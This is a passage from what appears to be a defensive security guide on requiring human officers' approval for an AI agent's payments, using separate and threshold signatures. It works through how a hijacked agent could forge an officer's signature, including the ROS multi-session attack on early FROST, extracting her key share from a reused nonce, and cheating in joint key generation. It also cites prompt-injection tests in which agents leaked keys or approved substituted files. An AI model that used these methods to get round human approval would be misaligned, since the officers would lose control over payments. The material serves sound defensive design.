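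Refusing by default can delay urgent actions. Suppose an agent detects a stolen password at 3 a.m. and requests approval to disable the account. Waiting until morning could be worse than acting on a false alarm. The officer can sign a standing mandate in advance that lets the agent disable accounts but not restore them. The agent then has her signed permission, so nobody has to treat her silence as consent.

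counter-sign is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can write and submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. IETF's *Internet-Drafts* states that such drafts have "no formal status" and can change or disappear at any time. This one expires on January 22, 2027. An earlier draft on human confirmation of agents' decisions, by Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, expired in April 2026 after six months without a new version. A vendor that advertises compliance with counter-sign is following one author's proposal, which may be a good one but is not a standard.

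### Schemes that only record approval

Some schemes produce signed evidence of a person's approval but don't stop an action that lacks it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes one such protocol, Human Delegation Provenance. At the start of a session, software signs a token recording who gave the authorization and what it covers, including a plain-language description. Whenever an agent passes the task on or acts on it, the token gains another signed entry. Each new signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody without the signing key can change or remove one unnoticed.

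Anyone who receives the token can check it offline in seven steps: the protocol version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the entries, the signature on each entry, the maximum number of entries, and whether the token belongs to the current session. None of these steps compares the action with what the person authorized. If the officer authorizes the agent to "pay this month's supplier invoices" and the agent sends $100,000 to a stranger, the token can still pass all seven checks. It can pass them again for the next payment, because it stays valid for 24 hours by default and no check limits it to one use.

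Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP "provides the record, not the enforcement". The application must decide whether an action fits the authorization. In the first version, one key signs every entry, so the entries don't prove which agent made them.

*EP Authorization Receipts* separates evidence from permission in a similar way. According to the August version, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization", and the decision remains with the server that grants access. The server can still use such evidence to block requests, but someone has to write the rule. For example, a payment server that refuses every request without a valid HDP token will at least block agents that have no authorization of any kind.

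A company can send a test payment without the officer's signature to find out whether its scheme requires approvals or only records them. If the payment goes through and an entry appears in a log, the scheme only records them. That may be enough for an action that can be reversed the next day. A blockchain payment can't be reversed, so the log would only help establish who was at fault after the money has gone.

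### Other routes to the action

The gate must be the only way to pay, but a company can easily overlook an officer's own login at the bank. An attacker who steals her password can send $50,000 from the bank's website without hijacking the agent or forging anything. The company should ask the bank for a list of every login, card and key that can move money from the account, and cancel those that the gate doesn't use. If it keeps a login for emergencies, the bank should require two people to approve each payment made with it.

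npm shows how many such routes a mature system can have. A package can have several publishing configurations, each of which allows one automated workflow to upload new versions. As GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains, npm accepts a request that matches any one of them. A project might have four configurations that can only add to the approval queue and a forgotten fifth that can publish directly. The fifth makes the other four irrelevant to an attacker who can run its workflow. GitHub recommends restricting all of them to the queue.

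An action that needs no approval can also have much the same effect as one that does. In September 2026, npm introduced access tokens that can add a package to the queue but can't publish it. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), these tokens can still move the labels that determine which version users get, such as `latest`. A hijacked agent could therefore point `latest` at an old version with a known security hole without anyone having to approve a release. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a stricter rule for publishing configurations, which can move labels only if a maintainer turns that permission on. Other ways around approval come from flaws that maintainers can't see. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports one, since fixed, that let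 attackers publish by registering abandoned project names.

**Administrator accounts.** Whoever administers the gate's server can usually read the bank credential or add a new "officer" to the list of keys. On GitHub, administrators can skip a required review unless the project switches that option off. The company should switch off such options, keep officers from administering the gate, and require two people for any change to the server.

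Automated credentials should have no administrative powers. npm allows some access tokens to skip two-factor authentication so that programs can use them. Until this summer, an attacker with such a leaked token could create more tokens or add himself as a maintainer. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced in July that these actions now require a person to pass a two-factor check. The tokens can still publish directly, but npm aims to end this in January 2027.

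**Recovery functions.** Officers lose phones, so they need a way to register a new key. If an emailed link is enough, anyone who can read an officer's email can register a key and sign as that officer. The company can't remove recovery without risking being locked out of its own account, but it can add a delay. npm now blocks publishing for 72 hours after a sign-in with a recovery code, a backup for a lost second factor, according to GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026). For owners of the most widely used packages, changing the account's email address triggers the same block, and npm alerts the old address, according to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026). The attacker may already control the new address, so the owner might not see an alert sent only there.

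A delay helps only if somebody notices in time and can stop the change. From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 63 hours, so 72 hours covers an ordinary weekend but not a long one. npm's hold also ends automatically, so a patient attacker gets full access if nobody reacts. The invoice company could be stricter and require the director to sign for the new key after the delay. Freezing the account should take effect at once and, like lowering a limit, need only one officer.

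Many smart contracts have a function that replaces their code, and the new code need not check any signatures, so whoever can call that function can in effect take the money. Safe accounts also allow *modules*, add-on contracts that can make payments without the owners' signatures. In a plain 2-of-3 account, the agent and one officer can together add a module or replace an owner. A hijacked agent could disguise such a change as routine maintenance, and an officer who carelessly approved it would give away the whole account rather than one payment.

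The company can choose a contract that nobody can upgrade, but then nobody can fix its bugs either. A more common solution is a *timelock*, a contract that publishes each proposed change and delays it, for example by seven days. During that time the officers can examine the new code, cancel the change or move the money elsewhere. The timelock has to cover modules and changes of owner as well as upgrades, and it has to cover its own settings because an attacker could otherwise first cut the delay to zero.

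## Producing one signature from a split key

Some verifiers accept only one signature, made with one key. An ordinary Ethereum account works this way, and so does software that checks each update against its publisher's public key. The invoice company can't use such a verifier to check both the agent's signature and an officer's, but it can split one private key between the agent and the officer so that they have to work together to sign. The verifier then receives a single signature and checks it in the usual way.

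In a threshold signature, each holder computes with a *key share*, and only the results of those computations leave the holder's device. If the key's digits were cut in half instead, each holder would know half of the secret, and somebody would have to put the halves together for every payment. That person could then keep the whole key.

### Two parties, one Schnorr signature

Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519, are the easiest kind to split. In a small example, everyone computes powers of 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The remainders repeat every eleven steps because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1. Exponents that leave the same remainder when divided by 11 therefore give the same result.

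The private key is an exponent *x*, and the public key is 2ˣ. A single signer would sign an action record like this:

1. She picks a *signing nonce* *k*, a fresh secret random number, and computes the *commitment* R = 2ᵏ.
2. She hashes R, the public key and the record together. The result is the *challenge* *c*.
3. She computes z = k + c × x. The signature is the pair (R, z).

The verifier recomputes the challenge and checks that 2ᶻ equals R times the public key raised to the power *c*. In this example, finding *x* from the public key takes at most eleven attempts. With the numbers used in practice, which have about 256 binary digits, nobody has a practical way to find *x* on today's computers.

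Step 3 only adds secrets and multiplies them by a public number, so two people can each do half of it. In this table, an arrow means "take the remainder".

| | Agent | Officer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key share | 3 | 5 | 8, which nobody computes |
| Public key | 2³ = 8 | 2⁵ = 32 → 9 | 8 × 9 = 72 → 3 |
| Signing nonce | 4 | 9 | 13 → 2, which nobody computes |
| Commitment | 2⁴ = 16 | 2⁹ = 512 → 6 | 16 × 6 = 96 → 4 |
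| Challenge | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial signature | 4 + 5 × 3 = 19 → 8 | 9 + 5 × 5 = 34 → 1 | 8 + 1 = 9 |

The signature is (4, 9), and the public key is 3. The verifier checks that 2⁹ and 4 × 3⁵, which is 972, leave the same remainder, and both leave 6. The verifier would do the same calculation for a signature made by one person.

The agent can't produce a valid signature alone. If it submits only its own partial signature, 8, the left side becomes 2⁸, which leaves 3 instead of 6. From the officer's commitment and her part of the public key, the agent can compute that 2 raised to her partial signature must leave 2. In the toy example, that exponent is obviously 1, but at full size, finding it is as hard as finding a private key. The officer faces the same problem if she tries to sign without the agent.

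The agent also cannot get her to approve one record and then use her partial signature for another. A different record gives a different challenge, say 7, which changes the agent's partial signature to 3. Adding her partial signature of 1 gives 4, which fails the check for both records.

The officer's partial signature doesn't reveal her share either, since for every possible share there is some nonce that would have produced a 1. That protection disappears if she uses the same nonce twice. Suppose she uses the nonce 9 again to answer a second challenge, 7. Her answer is 9 + 7 × 5 = 44, which leaves 0 when divided by 11. The agent can compute that her two answers differ by 1 and the challenges by −2, so her share times −2 must leave 1. Only 5 fits, so the agent now has both halves of the key.

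Computing the nonce from the record, as ordinary Ed25519 does to avoid bad random numbers, is dangerous with a split key. The agent could ask the officer to sign the same $7,200 payment twice, changing only its own nonce. Her nonce would stay the same while the challenge changed, which is the situation just described.

### Any two of three

To let the agent sign with either officer, the company can use a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that a straight line through one point can run in any direction until a second point fixes it.

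Take the line f(x) = 8 + 2x, again keeping remainders after division by 11. The private key is 8, the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder gets the height at another point:

- The agent gets f(1) = 10.
- The first officer gets f(2) = 12 → 1.
- The second officer gets f(3) = 14 → 3.

The agent can't learn anything about the key from its value of 10. Every possible key has a line that passes through the agent's point. If the key were 0, for example, the line's slope would be 10.

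Any two holders can find the height at zero by multiplying each share by a coefficient and adding the results. A holder's coefficient is the other holder's position divided by the difference between the two positions. If the agent (position 1) works with the second officer (position 3), the agent's coefficient is 3 ÷ (3 − 1), or 3 ÷ 2. Because the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, 3 ÷ 2 is the number that leaves 3 when doubled, which is 7 (14 leaves 3). The officer's coefficient is 1 ÷ (1 − 3), which is 5. Their shares are 10 and 3, so the total is 7 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 85, which leaves 8, the height at zero.

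Nobody should do that last sum when signing, because it puts the whole private key on one machine, where an attacker could copy it and from then on sign without the officer. Instead, each holder multiplies their own share by their own coefficient and uses the result in the two-party method. Here the agent gets 7 × 10 = 70 → 4, and the second officer gets 5 × 3 = 15 → 4. With the same nonces and challenge as before, their partial signatures are 4 + 5 × 4 = 24 → 2 and 9 + 5 × 4 = 29 → 7. These add up to 9, so the signature is again (4, 9).

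The agent and the first officer would also get (4, 9) from those two nonces, and so would the two officers. In practice the nonces are random, so every signature looks different, but none shows who made it. This is a problem for the company because an auditor can't tell from the signature which officer approved a payment. Another problem is that the officers can pay without the agent, as under any plain 2-of-3 rule.

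The weights from the separate-signature version also work here, and they fix the second problem. The company makes four shares, any three of which can produce a signature, and gives two to the agent and one to each officer. The shares are now points on a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. The agent needs one officer to sign, and the two officers can't sign without the agent because they have only two shares between them.

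The company can fix both problems by creating two keys, one split between the agent and the first officer and the other between the agent and the second. Signing with either key requires both of its holders, so a valid signature shows which officer took part. The verifier has to accept either public key. A server run by the company can easily do this, but an ordinary blockchain account can't, because its address is tied to one key.

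### Why adding partial signatures can fail

The method so far is safe if the officer's device finishes one signature before it starts the next. It can fail if many signatures are in progress at once, because if the device sends its commitment first, the agent can try several nonces of its own, and each one leads to a different challenge.

In *On the (in)security of ROS*, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues show how to turn that freedom into a forgery. Their attack also works at a small scale. A hijacked agent starts four harmless payments and collects a commitment from the officer's device for each. For each payment, it then looks for two nonces that would give challenges that differ by one, but doesn't yet choose between them.

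| Session | Officer's commitment | Possible challenges | Weight | Challenge sent | Officer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 or 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

1. The agent combines the four commitments, using the weights as exponents: 6 × 4² × 18⁴ × 13⁸ leaves 9. It uses 9 as the commitment for a fifth record, a $100,000 payment that the officer has never seen. Suppose the hash gives that record the challenge 7.
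2. The agent now needs the four challenges, multiplied by their weights, to add up to 7. With the lower challenge in every session, the total is 1 + 8 + 12 + 48 = 69, which leaves 3. That is 4 short, so the agent uses the higher challenge in session 3, which has a weight of 4. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 can make up any shortfall, just as four binary digits can represent any number up to 15.
3. The officer approves the four harmless payments, and her device answers 3, 0, 4 and 4. With the weights, these add up to 51, which leaves 7. This is exactly the partial signature she would have given on the fifth record.
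4. The agent adds its own part, 7 × 3 = 21 → 10, and gets 17 → 6. The forged signature is (9, 6). It passes, because 2⁶ and 9 × 3⁷ both leave 18.

She has approved four payments and the agent can make five. Nothing on her screen was false.

A real challenge has about 256 binary digits, so the full attack needs about 256 open sessions. At that size the agent can't find challenges exactly one apart, but it can get the same effect by dividing each weight by the gap between the two challenges. Benhamouda and colleagues ran the attack against *blind* signatures, in which the signer can't see what she is signing, and forged one within seconds once 256 sessions were open. The same attack works against two ordinary signers. It is slower with fewer sessions, and Benhamouda and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2³² steps with 128 sessions and 2⁵⁵ with 16.

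An officer who approves ten payments a day is hard to attack this way, because the agent would need about 256 records ready in advance and she would have to approve every one. The risk is greater if she approves in large batches, or if the second key share is on a server that signs automatically and handles thousands of requests at once. An app that uploads a stock of commitments to save time also makes the attack easier, since each unused commitment is an open session.

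### How FROST closes the gap

FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold) is the best-known fix, though its first version, from January 2020, had the same flaw. According to Benhamouda and colleagues, its designers changed the signing method that July. The current specification is *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591 in the numbered series of documents that describe how the internet works. It sets out two rounds and gives each signer two nonces instead of one.

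In round one, each signer picks two nonces and sends a commitment to each one to a *coordinator*, which passes messages between the signers. This step doesn't require knowing the record to be signed, so the officer's device can do it ahead of time.

In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the record and the full list of commitments. Each signer hashes the public key, the record, the list and a signer's number to get that signer's *binding factor*. Each signer then multiplies their second nonce by their own binding factor, adds their first nonce, and uses the total as their nonce for this signature.

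Suppose the agent's nonces are 4 and 1 and its binding factor is 3, so its combined nonce is 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. The second officer's nonces are 9 and 2 and her factor is 6, so hers is 9 + 6 × 2 = 21, which reduces to 10. The combined commitment is 2¹⁷, which leaves 18. If the challenge is 5 and each of them uses the adjusted key share 4 from before, their partial signatures are 5 and 8, which add up to 13 and reduce to 2. Both sides of the verifier's check leave 4, and the check doesn't reveal that FROST was used.

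The attack requires the officer's commitment to stay fixed while the agent compares two possible challenges. But if the agent changes one of its own nonces, the list of commitments changes, and so does her binding factor. If the factor becomes 8, she signs with 9 + 8 × 2 = 25 → 3 instead of 10. The agent must fix the commitment for its forged record before it knows which challenges to send, but that commitment now depends on those challenges, so the attack's arithmetic no longer works.

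Under the usual mathematical assumptions, FROST stays unforgeable even if an attacker controls the coordinator and all but one of the required signers. The agent can therefore coordinate a payment that needs both it and one officer, and still be unable to sign without her. It can block the payment by refusing to cooperate or sending a wrong partial signature, and FROST by itself doesn't prevent this. The invoice company can usually accept that risk, because a hijacked agent does less harm by blocking payments than by making them.

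The coordinator can identify who sent a wrong partial signature by checking each one separately. In the FROST example, the officer's commitment was 12, the remainder of 2¹⁰, and the public value for her adjusted share is 2⁴ = 16. Her partial signature, 8, passes because 2⁸ and 12 × 16⁵ both leave a remainder of 3. If a signer doesn't answer, there is nothing to check, so the company's own software has to detect the missing reply.

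Connolly and colleagues require each FROST signer to delete its nonces after one use and to make new ones from fresh random data. Their method mixes 32 random bytes with the signer's key share, which keeps the chance of an accidental repeat at or below one in 2¹²⁸ for up to 2⁶⁴ signatures. However, a phone that restored an old backup might reuse nonces that were still unused when the backup was made.

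FROST also leaves each signer to decide whether to sign the record. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they receive before signing it, and mention a digital-currency transaction as an example. If the officer's device completed round two automatically, her share would be just another machine key. She has to decide between the two rounds, after her device has the record and before it releases her partial signature.

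### Splitting an ECDSA key

FROST can produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 software accepts. It can't produce ECDSA signatures, which Bitcoin's older addresses and ordinary Ethereum accounts require. RFC 9591 includes versions of FROST for elliptic curves that ECDSA also uses, but those versions produce Schnorr signatures.

ECDSA is harder to split because of its signing equation:

s = (h + r × x) ÷ k

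Here *h* is the hash of the record, *r* is a public number taken from the commitment, *x* is the private key and *k* is the nonce. Schnorr signatures only add the two secrets, *x* and *k*, while ECDSA divides one by the other. If the agent and the officer each hold a part of *x* and a part of *k*, the ECDSA calculation combines the agent's part of one secret with the officer's part of the other, so they have to multiply two numbers, one held by each, without revealing them to each other.

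Yehuda Lindell's 2017 paper, *Fast Secure Two-Party ECDSA Signing*, describes how to produce one signature from a split key using encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The protocol also splits the secrets by multiplication rather than addition, which makes the division in the signing equation easier. The toy group can illustrate this because DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, uses the same equation in that kind of group.

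1. At setup, the agent gets the key share 3 and the officer gets 10. Their product is 30, which leaves 8, the same private key as before. The agent encrypts its 3 and gives her the result, which she can use in calculations but can't read.
2. For each signature, the agent picks the nonce 4 and the officer picks 6. The product is 24 → 2, so the commitment is 2² = 4 and *r* is 4. They can compute this without revealing their nonces, because each can raise the other's commitment to the power of their own.
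3. Suppose the hash is 5. The officer divides by her own nonce, which here means multiplying by 2, since 6 × 2 = 12 → 1. Working on the encrypted 3, she computes 2 × (5 + 4 × 10 × 3) = 250. She adds a random multiple of 11, so that the size of the number gives nothing away, and returns the encrypted total.
4. The agent decrypts it and takes the remainder, 8. It divides by its own nonce, which means multiplying by 3, and gets 24 → 2.

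A single signer would also have got 2, because (5 + 4 × 8) ÷ 2 is 37 ÷ 2, and replacing 37 with its remainder, 4, gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The officer releases her approval in step 3, and the agent finishes the signature. At setup, both parties must also prove that they followed the rules, for example that the encrypted number really is the agent's share. Software that leaves out such a proof may let a dishonest party extract the key.

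The DKLs protocols, named after Doerner, Kondi, Lee and shelat, instead multiply secrets using *oblivious transfer*, in which one party offers two numbers and the other chooses one to receive. The first party doesn't learn which number the second chose, and the second learns nothing about the other number.

Suppose the agent has 3 and the officer has 5, and they want two numbers that add up to the product, with all arithmetic done modulo 11. The officer writes 5 in binary, as 101. For each binary digit, starting from the right, the agent offers two numbers, a random one and the same one plus 3 times the digit's place value of 1, 2 or 4. If the random numbers are 7, 2 and 8, the pairs are (7, 10), (2, 8) and (8, 9). The officer takes the second number where her digit is 1 and the first where it is 0, so she gets 10, 2 and 9, which add up to 21, or 10 modulo 11. The agent adds its random numbers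 and keeps the negative, −17, which is 5 modulo 11. The two results add up to 15, the product, and neither party has seen the other's original number. Real protocols add checks against cheating.

Oblivious transfer usually needs less computation than Lindell's kind of encryption but sends more data. Both are fast enough when a person takes several seconds to read a payment. The company should probably care more about whether experts have examined its library, since both methods have many more steps than FROST where a programmer can make a mistake. If the company can choose a verifier that accepts Schnorr signatures, it can use FROST instead.

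### A phone and a server in everyday use

Smart-ID, an app people use to log in to services and sign documents in Estonia and its neighbours, is built on a split-key scheme called SplitKey. The user's phone has one share of the key and a server has the other.

SplitKey's designers published a version for RSA in 2017. RSA keys are fairly easy to share between two parties. In the earlier toy example, which keeps only remainders after division by 33, the private key 7 gave the signature 14 on the digest 5. That key can be split by giving 3 to the phone and 4 to the server. The phone computes 5³ = 125, which leaves 26, and the server computes 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 31. Multiplying the two results gives 26 × 31 = 806, which leaves 14, the same signature as before. The published scheme is more elaborate, but it also combines the two results by multiplication.

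The server makes a short PIN much more useful. The phone stores its share of the key encrypted under the PIN. A thief who copies the phone's memory could try every four-digit PIN in a moment, but each one produces a number that could be the right share. He can test a guess only by having the server complete a signature, and the server can detect a wrong result and lock the account after a few failures.

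The invoice company could use the same arrangement, with the agent only proposing payments. The officer's phone would have one share, and a server that enforces the limits would have the other. The server would check the agent's signature, the request number and the cumulative limit before adding its part. Giving this share to the server rather than the agent helps if the verifier is a blockchain account that checks only one signature, and not the limits or whether the approval has expired. Those checks have to happen before the signature is complete, because anyone who has it afterwards can submit it, and a hijacked agent with a share wouldn't make them.

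### Standards and quantum computers

RFC 9591 is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, a research body associated with the IETF. Connolly and colleagues describe it as the consensus of a group of cryptographers and note that it is not a standard. It is still a far better basis for a product than a vendor's own design, because it gives exact steps and test values that programmers can check their results against.

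NIST is at an earlier stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers in January to submit systems for public examination. Each submission needs a specification, open-source code, measurements and a statement about patents. For NIST's existing signature types, the signatures produced must pass ordinary verification. NIST wants to collect reference material that could lead to recommendations later, so it will not necessarily pick a winner.

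By October, NIST had listed 60 preview write-ups from three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. They include FROST, SplitKey, DKLs and several other ways to split ECDSA, but many concern encryption or proofs rather than signatures. NIST originally asked for complete packages by October 19, 2026, but now says it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks. Brandão and Peralta expected a first report on the submissions in about 2027, so a company that wants to split a key this year will have to choose a method without NIST's advice.

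Quantum computers make it harder to choose a signature scheme. A large one could break Schnorr and ECDSA signatures, just as it could break RSA. Splitting the private key gives no protection, because the attacker can compute it from the public key. Brandão and Peralta cite NIST's plan to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035.

The main replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST has standardized for single signers. Its signing equation looks much like Schnorr's, with a secret random value plus the challenge times the key. But the signer must discard any answer outside a certain range and try again, because a large answer could reveal something about the key. This makes ML-DSA much harder to split, since two people who share the key have to decide together whether to discard an answer without showing each other the discarded attempts.

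Three of the write-ups on NIST's list propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, named Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. Mithril and TALUS may be covered by patents or pending patents, according to their teams. Outside experts have had only months to study these proposals, so a company shouldn't yet rely on one to guard a large account.

Separate signatures avoid this difficulty. The agent and the officer can each have an ordinary ML-DSA key, and the gate checks both signatures. This requires only that the agent's software, the approval device and the gate all support ML-DSA.

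### Showing who signed

A valid threshold signature shows who took part only if every holder of a share must take part. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it shows that two holders did, but not which two. The company might log the partial signatures to identify them, but any two holders can forge the third's partial signature, because their two points on the line are enough to work out the third share. In the earlier example, the agent and the second officer could pool 10 and 3, find that the first officer's share is 1, and produce partial signatures in her name. This would break the rule against pooling shares, but a log is most useful when people dispute whether someone broke the rules. If each person had a separate key instead, her colleagues could not combine theirs to sign as her.

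Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo addressed this conflict in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022). They distinguish *accountable* schemes, whose signatures identify the signers, from *private* ones, whose signatures reveal nothing about them. In their own design, the public can see only that enough people signed, but someone with a secret *tracing key* can find out who they were. In one of their constructions, the signers encrypt an accountable signature for the holder of the tracing key and attach a proof that the encrypted signature is valid.

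The invoice company might give the tracing key to its auditor, so that suppliers and competitors would not learn which officer approves which payments. But a verifier needs special software to check such a signature, so the company loses the main practical reason for using a threshold signature. If the company's own gate checks the signatures and the company doesn't need to hide the signers, separate signatures are simpler and give the same evidence.

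Cryptographers often use "multisignature" to mean a single signature that is more compact than a set of separate ones. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, by Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, defines it as a single signature that convinces a verifier that every signer approved. Each signer has a complete key, but they have to work together to sign, and some of these schemes were open to the same many-session attack as early FROST. A company that buys a "multisig" product should ask whether it produces one joint signature or a set of separate ones.

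Separate signatures are usually better for a gate the company runs itself. The officer can use an ordinary passkey, whereas a threshold scheme needs an app that can store a share and carry out both rounds. Splitting the key makes sense mainly when an outside verifier accepts only one signature, or when the company doesn't want outsiders to see how many people approve its payments.

| | Multisignature (separate signatures) | Threshold signature |
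|---|---|---|
| Verifier support | The verifier must check several signatures and apply the signing rule | Any verifier that accepts the ordinary signature type will do, but it can't see the signing rule |
| Evidence of who signed | Each signature identifies the key that made it | Shows that enough holders took part; identifies them only if all must sign or if the scheme allows tracing |
| Interaction between signers | None; each can sign at any time | FROST needs two rounds, the first of which can take place in advance |
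| Changing signers | The company updates the list of public keys at every verifier | The public key can stay the same, but the holders need new shares and must destroy the old ones |
| Quantum-safe keys | Possible now with ordinary ML-DSA keys, if the devices and the gate support them | Threshold ML-DSA is still at the proposal stage |

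## Creating, guarding and replacing the keys

Separate signatures and split keys both fail if the agent's side obtains the officer's key. That can happen when the company creates the key, stores it, registers it with the gate, backs it up or replaces it.

### Making the keys

With separate signatures, the officer's own device should make her key pair and send out only the public key. For convenience, companies sometimes have one person or a setup script create everybody's keys on one computer and hand them out. If the agent runs on that computer, or can read the emails that carried the keys, it has the officer's key before she approves anything.

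A split key is harder to create because its shares have to work together as one key. The simplest method uses a *dealer*, a computer that creates the whole private key, computes the shares and sends one to each holder. The dealer should then delete the key, but nobody can check that it did. If the agent's server acts as the dealer, the agent has had the whole key from the start.

The holders can instead create the key jointly, as Torben Pedersen first described in 1991. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the private key was the height at zero of the line 8 + 2x, but no single holder has to choose that line. Each holder picks a secret line and sends every other holder the line's height at that holder's position. Each holder then adds up all the heights for their own position and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11.

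| Who picks the line | Secret line | Height at 1 (agent) | Height at 2 (first officer) | Height at 3 (second officer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 3 + 5x | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| First officer | 6 + x | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second officer | 10 + 7x | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 + 2x, which nobody computes | 21 → 10 | 12 → 1 | 25 → 3 |

The totals are the same three shares as before, but no machine has ever held the 8.

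A dishonest holder could send a wrong height, so each holder also publishes 2 raised to each of the two numbers in their line, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The agent publishes 8 for 2³ and 9 for 2⁵, since 32 leaves a remainder of 9. The first officer received a height of 2 from the agent, so she checks that 2² and 8 × 9² = 648 leave the same remainder, and both leave 4.

The agent can also cheat by waiting for the other holder to announce first. Suppose it is creating a two-party key with the officer, and she announces her part of the public key, 9. The agent picks a private key, say 6, whose public key is 2⁶ = 64 → 18. It divides 18 by 9 and announces 2 as its own part. The combined public key is 18, and the agent can sign alone because it knows the private key. To prevent this, each holder must prove that they know the private number behind the part they announce. With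 numbers of realistic size, the agent could not do so, because it got its part by division and doesn't know the private number behind it.

Even a key made in the right place gives no protection if an attacker can guess it. In July 2026, thieves began emptying bitcoin accounts whose keys came from Coldcard, a device made by the Canadian company Coinkite. According to *The Coldcard Exploit*, by the law firms WeirFoulds and Edmonds Marshall McMahon, a software update in March 2021 confused two functions for producing random numbers. One used electrical noise in the device, and the other was a weak substitute for boards without that hardware. The build process checked only that the hardware generator was present, not that it was switched on. The thieves could therefore work out keys on ordinary computers without touching the devices. Fortune (2026) reports that they drained 1,196 addresses in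 41 minutes and took an estimated 1,816 bitcoin in all, worth about $116 million by the law firms' figures.

The invoice company can limit the damage from such a fault by using one maker's hardware for the agent's key and another's for the officers' keys. A fault in either product alone would then not be enough to allow a large payment.

### Storing them in hardware

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes three common ways to give an agent a key, all of which can leak it. Any tool the agent calls can read a key in an ordinary file. A software vault hides the stored key but loads it into a program's memory when the program needs it. An isolated container can keep the key off the disk, but the key is still in memory. The paper cites OpenClaw, an agent framework that leaked private keys in under five minutes because of instructions in an email.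 The officer's key is just as exposed if she keeps it in a file on a laptop where an AI assistant also runs.

A hardware keystore, such as a security key or a chip in a laptop, makes the key internally and returns only signatures. Malicious software can't copy the key, but it may still be able to use it. Sambrook and Sovio point out that the hardware signs any request that arrives through a valid session, whether it came from the user or from text planted in a document. In their tests on three models that followed planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without extra protection and in none when all their protections were on.

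Those protections rely on a person wherever the software can't be given the right answer in advance. If the user has already registered the hash of the document to be signed, the software signs only that document. Otherwise, it prompts a person to approve or reject the request. A language model that compared requests with the user's instructions could not replace this human check. When the attacker replaced `contract.txt` with a file named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the model approved it in all 60 trials.

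Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $6.3 billion in October 2026 to attackers who seem to have used its signing system rather than copied its keys. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process, then used it and an internal AI tool to take control of two engineers' devices. One of the engineers had permission to deploy programs, and the attackers used his credentials to run a script that launched the theft. In an early statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, Binance said it had found no evidence that a private key had leaked.

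The officer's key therefore needs hardware that won't sign without her touch or PIN, on a device that the agent's software can't operate. Keeping a key in a locked server room doesn't prevent misuse by programs that are allowed to send it signing requests.

### Enrolling a key with attestation

The gate can't see where a public key came from. A key made in a file on the agent's server looks exactly like one made in the officer's security key. *Attestation* deals with this. It is a statement, signed with a key that the manufacturer put in the device, that a particular key pair was made inside that device and that the private key cannot leave it. It works as follows:

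1. At the factory, the manufacturer installs an attestation key in the device and signs a certificate for it.
2. When the officer enrols, the gate sends her device a fresh challenge. The device makes her key pair, and signs the new public key, the challenge and its model number with the attestation key.
3. The gate checks that signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, which the company obtained beforehand. It then checks that the model is on its own list of acceptable devices.

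If the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the hardware, the gate has now confirmed that no copy of the private key exists in a file, but not whose key it is. An attacker can buy the same model in a shop and get an equally valid attestation. The attestation may not even distinguish one device from another, because manufacturers commonly install the same attestation key in a large batch of devices to stop websites from tracking their owners.

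Attestation doesn't verify the quality of the random numbers either. A device with Coldcard's fault could correctly attest that it had made a key internally, and an attacker could still guess the key. The company should also check that the attestation covers where the key was made. Some hardware accepts a key from outside and then blocks its export, as Sambrook and Sovio mention. A copy of such a key may remain wherever the key was stored before.

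Many phones copy passkeys to the owner's cloud account. The passkey standard includes a flag that shows whether a key can be backed up this way, but the gate cannot verify the flag without attestation. For large payments, the gate should accept only attested keys that stay on one device.

The company still has to confirm that the key belongs to the officer. An emailed link is as risky for enrolment as for recovery, especially since an agent that processes invoices may well be able to read company mail.

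The director can enrol the officer more safely in person. The officer makes the key in front of him and approves a harmless test record, and he sees the gate accept it under her name. The director and another officer then sign the change to the list of keys. No earlier officer can sign for the first key, so the company should enrol it before the gate has access to any money.

### Backing them up

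If a key can't leave a device, the officer loses it when she loses the device. She may be tempted to choose a key she can copy and keep the copy in a cloud drive, a password manager or a photo of the recovery words. An agent that helps with office work may have access to all three. The company should check whether any login available to the agent can open any copy or reset the password of the account that holds it. If so, the agent can obtain the officer's key.

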